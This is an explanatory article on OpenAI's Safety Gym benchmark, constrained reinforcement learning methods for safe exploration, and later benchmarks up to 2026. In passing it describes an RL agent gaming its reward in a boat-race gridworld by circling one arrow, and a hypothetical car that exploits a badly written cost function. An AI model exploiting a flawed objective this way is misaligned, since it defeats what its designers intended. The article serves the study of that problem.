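# OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and what became of safe-exploration benchmarks

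## Safe exploration and the case for constraints in 2019

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring whether an agent can avoid harm while it is still learning. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it on 21 November 2019 with a paper explaining its design, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. In the paper, Ray and colleagues argued that designers should use constraints, stated separately from the goal, to tell a learning system what it must not do. They built the tasks to measure progress on algorithms that work this way.

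### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, a program that might control a robot, for example, to collect as much reward as possible by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the resulting state of the world. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually written π, and in Safety Gym the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make behaviour that led to more reward more likely. An episode is one run of a task from start to reset, and the return is the total reward over an episode. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to RL gives the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and in the policy's choices.

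A reinforcement learning agent can only learn by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The launch post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a robot arm in a factory that has to learn to assemble widgets. At the start of training the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone working nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent from doing serious harm while it learns. An arm that breaks someone's wrist during training has failed at this, even if it later assembles widgets flawlessly.

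OpenAI said that a single robot arm is easy to make safe by putting a barrier around it or cutting the power when a person comes close. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had made the same point about a robot helicopter, which engineers can program to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such fixes work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in far more ways than anyone could write rules for.

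"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including safe exploration. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. He and his colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems, but they wanted a broad suite of test environments with conceptually different pitfalls, so that an agent could not pass by memorising one kind of catastrophe.

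Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built an early version of such a suite the next year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned eight safety problems into small puzzles on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In the one for safe exploration, a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to a goal without touching the water. The agent receives its distance from the nearest water and is meant to keep it above zero from the first step of training. Two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned the route, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process because neither has any mechanism for using the distance reading.

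Leike and colleagues considered specification problems, where the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, more pressing than robustness problems, where the reward is right but hard to earn. They classed safe exploration as a robustness problem. They argued that an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to overcome robustness problems but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument fits safe exploration poorly, because the agent learns to avoid the water only after more than a hundred broken robots, and safe exploration is meant to prevent that damage. As a next step they suggested 3D worlds with physics, which fairly describes what OpenAI released two years later.

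### Constraints instead of penalties

By 2019 different papers on safe exploration used different environments and different evaluation procedures, so researchers had trouble comparing methods. They also disagreed about what "safe" should mean mathematically. One school asked that the agent never enter a state from which it can't return. Ray and colleagues thought this a decent rule of thumb for some robots and irrelevant in many other cases, since it forbids irreversible good actions along with the bad ones. Others worked with the reward alone, for instance by limiting how much the return varies, which in their view muddles doing the task well with doing it safely. They proposed that the field standardise on constrained RL, whose usual mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process, they took from Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

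$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here π is a policy and J_r(π) is its expected return, which ordinary RL maximises. Each of the k cost functions c_i records one kind of unsafe event, separately from the reward. J_ci(π) is the expected total of that cost under π, computed in the same way as the return. A human picks each limit d_i. A policy that exceeds any limit is ruled out, however high its return, and the best policy is the one with the highest return among those that remain. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all unsafe events into a single cost, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

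A limit on average cost does not restrict how the costs are spread across episodes. A policy that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets a limit of 25, and so does one that takes none for 39 episodes and then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a danger zone. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticised the formula for treating rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and proposed a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. The framework allows stricter versions. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average over the worst cases, but they used the plain average for the benchmark.

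OpenAI's launch post illustrates the case for constraints over penalties with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary RL, the designer fixes the fine before training starts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trip pays $10, cautious driving completes ten trips a day without a collision, and reckless driving completes twenty trips with one collision. At a fine of $50, cautious driving earns $100 a day and reckless driving earns $150, so training will produce a reckless driver. The fine has to exceed $100 for cautious driving to earn more. A designer who knew these figures in advance could set the fine correctly, but the figures depend on driving styles that the agent has yet to discover.

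In constrained RL the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and leaves the fine to the algorithm. One standard way to do this is an update rule that appears in Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

The fine is λ, the current collision rate is J_c(π), the acceptable rate is d, and α sets how fast the fine changes. When the collision rate is above d, the bracket is positive and the fine rises, past $100 if necessary. When the rate is below d, the fine falls, but never below zero. OpenAI summed up the difference as "we pick outcomes", with the algorithm working out the trade-offs.

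Ray and colleagues gave two arguments against a fixed penalty. One is that a designer who knows what level of safety is acceptable can't tell before training which penalty will achieve it. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. The margin between these failures can be narrow. Achiam and colleagues had trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe region smaller than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward but heavily violated the safety constraint. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

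The other argument is that safe exploration requires every policy during training to be safe, while a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end guarantees nothing about the earlier ones. Ray and colleagues wrote that constraints resolve both problems. This seems right for the choice of penalty but too generous about safety during training. A constraint expresses the requirement, but an algorithm still has to meet it, and an adjustable penalty goes up only after the collisions have happened. Achiam and colleagues had made this point in 2017. The update rule above gives a guarantee only for the policy at the end of training, so they designed their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), to stay close to the limit at every update.

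Near the end of their paper, Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard algorithms that keep no store of past experience and build no model of the environment "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". The launch post had raised the prospect of a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any, but nothing in the formula makes that possible.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

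Many AI safety researchers at the time had a different concern, alignment, which means getting an agent to behave as its user intends. In RL, misalignment usually starts with a reward function that looks right but isn't. In one of the DeepMind gridworlds, a boat race, the agent earns reward for driving over arrows on the track. It can earn as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow as by going around the track, and both algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to do this.

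A cost function is open to the same kind of mistake, since somebody has to write it. A designer who puts a cost on collisions and forgets about near misses may get a car that passes within centimetres of cyclists and stays under its limit all day. Amodei and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty in 2016 with a robot that carries a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but there may be many different kinds of "vase", and it may not be feasible to list them all. On this view constrained RL takes the problem of specifying what we want out of the reward function and puts it in the cost function, where it is just as hard. Much of the safety research of those years was trying to get rid of hand-written safety rules altogether, by learning objectives from human data. (Researchers also argued in online forums in 2019 and 2020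 about whether safe exploration, so defined, was a safety problem at all.)

Ray and colleagues raised the objection in their own paper, and the simplest part of their answer was that constraints are compatible with learning from people. A method that learns a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function from them. For example, researchers could show people two clips of a robot and ask which is more dangerous, instead of the usual question of which is better.

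They labelled the rest of their argument as conjecture, namely that constraints would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents would meet those requirements more robustly. They reasoned that a learning algorithm generally needs less data when it can exploit the structure of its problem, and that dividing instructions into "dos" (the reward) and "don'ts" (the costs) provides useful structure. A reward function for assembling widgets may be of little help with doodads, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building. Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested something similar, that harmful side effects may be more alike across tasks than goals are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should probably avoid knocking over furniture.

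The idea is plausible, though striking a human is about the most favourable example for it. Safety Gym itself includes a prohibition that makes sense only in relation to the agent's goal. In the button-pressing tasks, the agent incurs a cost for pressing any button except the highlighted one, and the highlighted one changes as soon as the agent presses it. Ray and colleagues did not test transfer or learned costs in their 2019 experiments, and listed both as future work. Even if their conjectures are true, a cost function learned from people can still be wrong in places that matter. The reply therefore gives reasons to think that constraints are a convenient form for safety requirements, but it does not answer the objector's main point.

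### What OpenAI expected

In 2019 RL agents learned mostly or entirely in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expected that to change, because they thought developers would struggle to build good enough simulators of very complex systems, or of people interacting with AI. Developers would then train agents directly in the real world, so Ray and colleagues argued that safe exploration should be "a critical focus area for RL research". The launch post was slightly more cautious, describing what would matter if deep RL moved into robotics or internet-based tasks.

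OpenAI's researchers hoped the field would adopt a common formalism. They pointed to the progress RL in general had made with shared benchmarks such as the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games used to compare algorithms. They hoped that with constrained RL as the standard formulation and Safety Gym as the standard test, work on safe exploration could make measurable progress in the same way.

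In its launch post, OpenAI also expected that people would eventually measure the safety of AI systems much as they already measured accuracy. Developers could build such scores into their own testing, and governments could potentially use them to set standards. In June 2019, five months before the release, OpenAI (2019) had sent comments on AI standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. OpenAI described a still unpublished project, "Environments for safe exploration", and thought it likely that the research community would one day standardise on some set of such environments. An agent meant for a factory, for instance, might first have to show on standard tests that it could explore safely. OpenAI proposed that NIST set up an "AI Safety Testbed" with its own computing cluster, a small robotics facility for trying out safety techniques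 on real machines, and a software test suite open to everyone, including industry.

OpenAI also hoped that open, shared systems like Safety Gym would make it easier for AI developers across the sector to collaborate on safety. It planned to continue the research itself, and the post closes by inviting readers who wanted to work on safe exploration to apply for a job.

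## The environments and what the first experiments found

OpenAI's proposed shared test is a set of 27 simulated environments in which a robot must do a job in a cluttered arena. Ray and colleagues built them on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and based the dangers loosely on those in robotics. They also released the tool they used to build the environments, so other researchers could combine robots, jobs and dangers into new ones.

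### Robots, tasks and hazards

Every environment pairs one of three robots with one of three tasks. Point, the simplest robot, moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate both even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything useful.

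In the Goal task the robot must reach a marked circle, in Button it must press whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it must move a box into a circle. When the robot succeeds, the environment sets a new target and the episode continues.

Five kinds of object can incur a cost:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, though nothing physically stops it.
- Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
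- Pillars are rigid obstacles.
- Buttons incur a cost when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects that it has to keep clear of.

A pillar blocks the robot's path, so even an agent trained only to maximize reward has some reason to steer around it. A hazard doesn't slow the robot, so the cost is the only reason to avoid it.

Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. The nine level 0 environments contain nothing unsafe and are for checking that an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 adds a few dangers and level 2 adds many, and these two levels make up the 18 environments of the benchmark itself. Ray and colleagues thought that agents could succeed in many earlier RL benchmarks, including Atari games, with little or no ability to generalise. Safety Gym therefore places objects at new random positions at the start of every episode, so that an agent can't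 succeed by memorising a route.

PointGoal1, in which the Point robot does the Goal task at level 1, is among the easiest of the 18 environments. The robot senses the arena through a simulated lidar rather than an overhead view. The lidar gives separate readings for each kind of object, so the robot can tell roughly how far away the nearest hazard is in each direction. In Safety-Gymnasium, a later remake of the suite, the arena holds eight hazards and one vase, and the vase does not count toward the safety cost at this level.

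The robot earns a small reward for getting closer to the goal and a larger one for reaching it. A hazard often lies on the straight line between the robot and the goal. Driving through it is quicker than going around, but each step inside adds 1 to the episode's cost. If a crossing takes ten steps, the robot can cut through two hazards in an episode and stay under the cost limit of 25. When the robot reaches the goal, a new goal appears elsewhere and the hazards stay where they are. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the environment generates a new layout.

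### Scoring an agent

At the end of each training run, Ray and colleagues recorded the finished policy's average return and average cost per episode. They also recorded the cost rate, which describes the training itself and is the total cost over the whole run divided by the number of steps.

Their main ranking rule puts any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, however high its return. Between two agents that keep the limit after the same amount of training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

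This is a slightly odd rule for a benchmark of safe exploration, because it ranks agents first by their finished policies. Suppose one agent averages 10 unsafe steps per episode for nearly all of training and ends at 26, while another averages 200 and ends at 24. The second agent ranks higher, although it took far more unsafe steps during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that other rules might suit other situations.

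They called the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and defended it at more length. They argued that it counts every unsafe step, including those below the limit, and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also acknowledged that a very long run can average away a bad start, and that a run whose costs swing wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, training meets the limit on average if the cost rate is at most 0.025. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so a run can contain up to 250,000 unsafe steps and still satisfy the constraint on average. For Doggo agents, which trained for 100 million steps, the maximum is 2.5 million.

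These totals are no objection to constrained RL in general, since a designer can choose a much lower limit. But they show that "safe while learning" in these experiments meant holding the accident rate at a level someone had accepted beforehand. That is a sensible aim if an unsafe step means a scuffed bumper, but for the factory arm that might break someone's wrist, an acceptable limit would be close to zero. Ray and colleagues did not test their algorithms at limits that low.

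### How the algorithms enforce a limit

Two of the five algorithms in the experiments, PPO and TRPO, are standard RL methods that ignore cost. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, because a single bad update can ruin a neural network's performance. PPO aims to do the same with a simpler method. Ray and colleagues included both to check that agents trained to maximize only reward behave unsafely in these environments.

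PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the adjustable penalty λ, the collision fine of the driving example, to these two. They look for a solution to

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected cost and d the limit, as before. Training goes in rounds. The agent first runs its current policy for a batch of steps, 30,000 of them for Point and Car, which is 30 episodes. The algorithm averages the cost of those episodes and moves λ up or down accordingly. It then adjusts the network to favour actions that bring high reward after subtracting λ times their cost. A full run for Point or Car comes to about 333 rounds.

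Because λ carries over from one round to the next, it can lag behind the agent's behaviour. Achiam and colleagues had seen this in 2017 with their four-legged robot. Its costs stayed around the limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training, and then rose too quickly for the penalty to keep up.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the fifth algorithm and their answer to this problem, works out a new penalty from scratch at every update:

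1. It runs the current policy and estimates from the data how small changes to the network would affect return and cost.
2. It looks for the change with the highest predicted return, among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one.
3. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest.
4. It checks the proposed step against the data and shortens it until the estimates satisfy the conditions.

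In symbols, the problem in step 2 is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

π_k is the current policy and π is the candidate. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more return action a leads to in state s than the current policy's average choice, and A_c is the same quantity for cost. The discount factor γ sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. The last condition caps the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities at δ.

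Both averages use actions from the new policy but states from the old one, since the algorithm has no data on where the new policy would take the robot. If an update sends the robot into a part of the arena it used to avoid, the prediction can miss the costs incurred there. Achiam and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit. But the bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at the common setting of γ = 0.99, so it rules out very little in practice.

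### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained every algorithm three times in each of the 18 environments, using a different random seed each time. They tuned the settings by hand and warned readers not to treat the scores as the best each method could do. The table gives their averages, scaled so that PPO scores 1. Violation is how far the final cost exceeds the limit, so an agent that stays within the limit scores 0.

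| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Point only | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.436 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.005 | 0.552 |

The Lagrangian methods came very close to meeting the cost limit, and their cost rates during training were about a quarter of PPO's, but they lost most of the return. CPO earned far more reward, but its excess over the limit was 59% of that of PPO, which is not trained to limit cost, and the ranking rule gives CPO no credit for its higher return.

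This result reversed an earlier finding by Joshua Achiam, who shared first authorship of the Safety Gym paper with Alex Ray and had led the work on CPO. In the 2017 experiments, CPO held costs near the limit, while a Lagrangian method with otherwise equivalent updates kept overshooting or overcorrecting. OpenAI reported the reversal in its launch post, calling the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO".

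The 2017 version of CPO included a learned model of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, which made it more cautious. The 2019 version left this model out, but that probably explains little of the difference in results, because CPO had nearly met its limits in 2017 even without the model. In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) blamed the cost prediction. CPO had kept the predicted cost within the limit as designed, but the prediction was a poor guide to the real cost in these harder environments.

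The contrast between CPO and the Lagrangian methods looks solid even with only three seeds per environment, because it holds for each robot. CPO's violation was 0.353 with Point, 0.361 with Car and 1.065 with Doggo, while neither Lagrangian method exceeded 0.054 with any robot. The low returns of the Lagrangian methods are less certain, since better tuning might have raised them.

The returns also depended heavily on how crowded the arena was. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.509 on the level 1 environments and 0.153 on level 2. With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods got almost no return, although PPO and TRPO had taught the same robot to walk. The Lagrangian methods' near-perfect safety scores mean little here, because a Doggo that stands still in a Goal task stays within any safety limit. Perhaps the penalty grew large before the robot could walk well enough to gain reward. Ray and colleagues left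 safe walking as an open problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that the hardest environments might be beyond the techniques of the time.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that algorithms like these five must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Each algorithm learns from a batch of data and then discards it, so an agent that has learned to avoid hazards stops collecting data about them, and a later update can send it back in. This limits how low the cost rate can go, however well someone tunes the penalty. For this reason, Ray and colleagues considered algorithms with a memory or a learned model of the environment especially promising.

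### The penalty as a feedback controller

The next advance from the same circle kept the Lagrangian method and changed how its penalty moves. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reported that under the plain method, costs overshot the limit or oscillated around it in most Safety Gym environments. They traced the problem to the update rule, which makes the penalty a running sum of past excess costs. Control engineers know this as integral control and know that it tends to oscillate. Their usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

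$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

Δ is the current excess, J_c − d. I is the running sum of these excesses, which the algorithm keeps from falling below zero. ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer sets the three weights K. If K_P and K_D are zero, the formula reduces to the plain Lagrangian method.

An invented example shows what the proportional term does. The limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and K_P is 0.02, and the average cost falls from 65 to 15 over four rounds of training.

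| Round | Average cost | Excess over limit | Penalty from the sum alone | Penalty with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With the sum alone, the penalty is weakest in the round with the highest cost and is still at its peak when the cost falls to the limit. It keeps the agent cautious for some time after that, then shrinks until the agent becomes reckless and the cycle starts again. With the proportional term, the penalty is high from the start and decreases as the cost falls. The derivative term has no effect here because the cost never rises, but when costs are climbing, it raises the penalty before they reach the limit.

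In DoggoButton1, where the four-legged robot has to press buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at each of four limits from 50 to 200 while returns stayed good. Stooke and colleagues then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50 and four runs per setting. Without the proportional term, a high enough K_I also stopped the oscillations, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the return fell. With the term, most of the oscillation disappeared for K_I above 0.0001 and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so a thousandfold range of settings worked. The proportional term also reduced the total excess cost during training in all four environments that they studied in detail, at every K_I below about 0.1.

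Stooke and colleagues called this a new state of the art on Safety Gym. The improvement over the plain Lagrangian method is convincing, since both versions used the same network and training set-up. Their progress on the Doggo problem of 2019 is harder to judge, because they also used a larger network with a memory of recent observations and set looser limits. A limit of 200 allows one unsafe step in five, or 8 million over a training run of 40 million steps.

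They also measured training safety by the cost above the limit. A few months earlier, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, had argued against such measures, saying that unsafe steps below the limit also carry risk.

Achiam later wrote that oscillation would rule out the plain Lagrangian method wherever the limit is a safety margin against a catastrophe that must never happen. A PID controller reduces the oscillation, but it still sets the penalty from costs the agent has already incurred. How much it helps may also depend on the set-up. In the *Saute RL* (2022) experiments, PID control did not perform significantly differently from TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

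## How academic researchers used and replaced it

Among academics who work on constrained RL, Safety Gym became the common test that OpenAI had hoped for. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a later benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, calls it the most famous safety-oriented RL library. In 2026 researchers were still testing new algorithms on its tasks or close descendants of them, often with the same cost limit of 25.

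OpenAI released the Safety Gym paper as a PDF marked "Preprint. Under review", and researchers still cite it as a preprint. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, lists it under the preprint number of *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019), an unrelated comparison of algorithms that learn Atari games from a fixed set of data.

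Many researchers used only a small part of the suite. In a footnote to *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) remark that earlier work typically showed results only on the simplest environment, where the Point robot does the Goal task. They give no count, and the claim makes their own tests on six environments look more thorough. If the claim is even roughly right, it matters, because testing only on the simplest environment leaves out the four-legged Doggo robot, with which the Lagrangian methods got almost no reward in 2019.

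### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym was also hard to install because it runs the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, a package that needed particular compiler versions. Updates and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which works with MuJoCo directly and installs with one command.

Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks and added to both. The new robots include a racing car and a four-legged Ant. In one new task, the robot earns reward for circling as fast as it can without leaving a safe area, and in another it has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In multi-agent versions, several agents each control part of one robot's body. Agents can also use camera images, with or without depth, instead of lidar. In a separate set of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball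 while one finger stays within a restricted range of movement.

Ji and colleagues then tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments. Constraints worked well in the speed-limit tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward. The navigation tasks, with their random layouts, were harder. In their results for 20 of these, all at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was within the limit in 14 tasks and CPO's in 8. Ray and colleagues had found the same order in 2019. Doggo also remained difficult. In the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian brought its cost to zero but earned only 5% of PPO's reward. When the racing car had to press buttons, none of the eight constrained algorithms met the cost limit or earned more than 2% of PPO's reward.

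Ji and colleagues report that PID control, the feedback method of Stooke and colleagues, reduced oscillation and that costs rose far above the limit less often during training. But its final policies met the limit in only 9 of the 20 navigation tasks, five fewer than plain PPO-Lagrangian.

They also compared their code with two older libraries, one of them OpenAI's. On the easy PointGoal1 task, CPO earned between 28% and 81% of PPO's reward depending on the implementation, and its cost ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 times the limit. This makes published rankings less reliable, because a researcher who reports beating CPO may have beaten only one implementation of it.

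Other groups built suites for needs that Safety Gym did not meet. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) supplies the equations of motion for a cart-pole and simple quadrotors and adds disturbances, so that researchers can compare RL with classical control. Zhao and colleagues extended Safety Gym with drones, robot arms and hazards that chase the robot. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) replaces robot tasks with nine industrial planning problems, such as deciding when to switch power generators on and off. Safety-Gymnasium remained the main successor, and Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for safe RL with continuous control.

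### The state of the art in 2026

Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology released CRAX in June 2026. It runs the simulation and the training on a graphics processor, and its peak simulation speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their main experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, fifty times as long as the 2019 runs with Point and Car, and they repeated each run with ten seeds.

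CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and others are new, such as making a humanoid walk under a low ceiling. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-RL methods, with ordinary PPO for reference, and counted a final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last column shows the number of environments in which each method had the highest return of all the safe policies.

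| Method | How it treats cost | Safe (of 24) | Best safe return (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID control | Adjusts a penalty using a feedback controller | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
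| FOCOPS | Restricts each update by its expected cost | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |

No method did best on every measure. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the environments but had the best safe return in only two, so it was still as cautious as in 2019. P3O had the best safe return most often but exceeded the limit in seven environments.

Comparing PPOCost with PPO-Lagrangian gives good evidence for the 2019 argument that a designer can't know the right fixed penalty in advance. PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, was safe in seven of the eight tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty, was safe in seven at level 1 and all eight at both level 2 and level 3. The level 1 figures slightly overstate every method's safety, because two of those tasks are so lenient that even PPO stays within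 the limit.

Learning from camera images remained largely unsolved. In five of the eight tasks, no method, not even PPO, learned a meaningful policy from images, so the difficulty there is learning the task at all. In the other three, agents earned less reward than with the usual sensor readings and had more trouble staying within the cost limit.

The speed of CRAX also let Tomilin and colleagues check how many seeds a fair comparison needs. They ran every method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and measured the 95% confidence interval around the average final score. The interval extended about 40% of the average to either side with three seeds and 22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it only slowly. If two methods averaged 100 and 130 over three seeds, 40% intervals would run from 60 to 140 and from 78 to 182, so the order could easily be luck. On two tasks the interval was narrower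 with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to agree.

The contrast between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in 2019 is large enough to survive this, but small differences on a single task are unreliable when they come from only three seeds. The uncertainty is greatest on the hardest tasks, where an improvement would matter most. With ten seeds, the interval was around 5% on CRAX's Point Goal but still around 30% on several harder tasks.

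Tuning can also change a ranking. PPO has a setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how far each update can move the policy. Lowering it on Point Push raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it.

### A limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a cost limit of 25 is the wrong goal where any unsafe event is a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero for ten existing algorithms.

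A cost limit of zero causes trouble for the Lagrangian methods. Costs can't fall below zero, so the penalty can only rise. If it starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it stays there. CPO also struggles, because it ignores reward whenever no nearby policy meets the limit, and with a limit of zero that happens for much of its training.

Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, asks each update for only part of the available cost reduction:

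$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr)$$

π_k is the current policy, c_k* is the lowest expected cost among policies close to it, and β is a fraction, 0.75 in the main experiments. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest-cost nearby policy would have a cost of 32, the update has to bring the cost down to 34, and it can pick the policy with the highest return that meets this requirement. Setting β to 1 essentially recovers CPO.

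Wagner and colleagues tested this on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reported the share of episodes without an unsafe step. With the Point robot in the level 2 Goal task, SB-TRPO had no unsafe steps in 68% of episodes. CPO reached 86%, but with a negative return, which in this task means the robot tended to move away from its goal. No method came near perfect safety on the harder tasks.

The same result shows that a policy can meet the 2019 standard and still do something unsafe in about one episode in three. SB-TRPO's average cost in that task was 18, below the old limit of 25. But 68% of episodes had no cost at all, so the remaining 32% must have averaged about 56 unsafe steps each.

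### Harm during training

Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and call safe exploration "beyond our scope". They study the finished policy instead. Robots trained in simulation need that work, but OpenAI had made the tasks to study harm during training.

Most successors have moved partly in the same direction. Ji and colleagues' main tables give final reward and cost, and a chart shows how often costs were far above or below the limit during training. Zhao and colleagues kept the cost rate, the 2019 measure of harm throughout training, and plotted it beside reward and final cost. They also set the cost limit to zero and found that CPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty meeting it.

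The main results in CRAX cover final policies. In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues also measure harm during training, for four methods at level 1, as the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit, averaged over training. Ray and colleagues had argued against this kind of measure. A reader choosing a method by the main table could pick P3O, which has the most wins there but had the highest excess of the four in every task but one. In the Humanoid Velocity task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe.

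PID control looks better by this measure. Stooke and colleagues had designed it to reduce violations of the limit, and it exceeded the limit less than plain PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either method went over.

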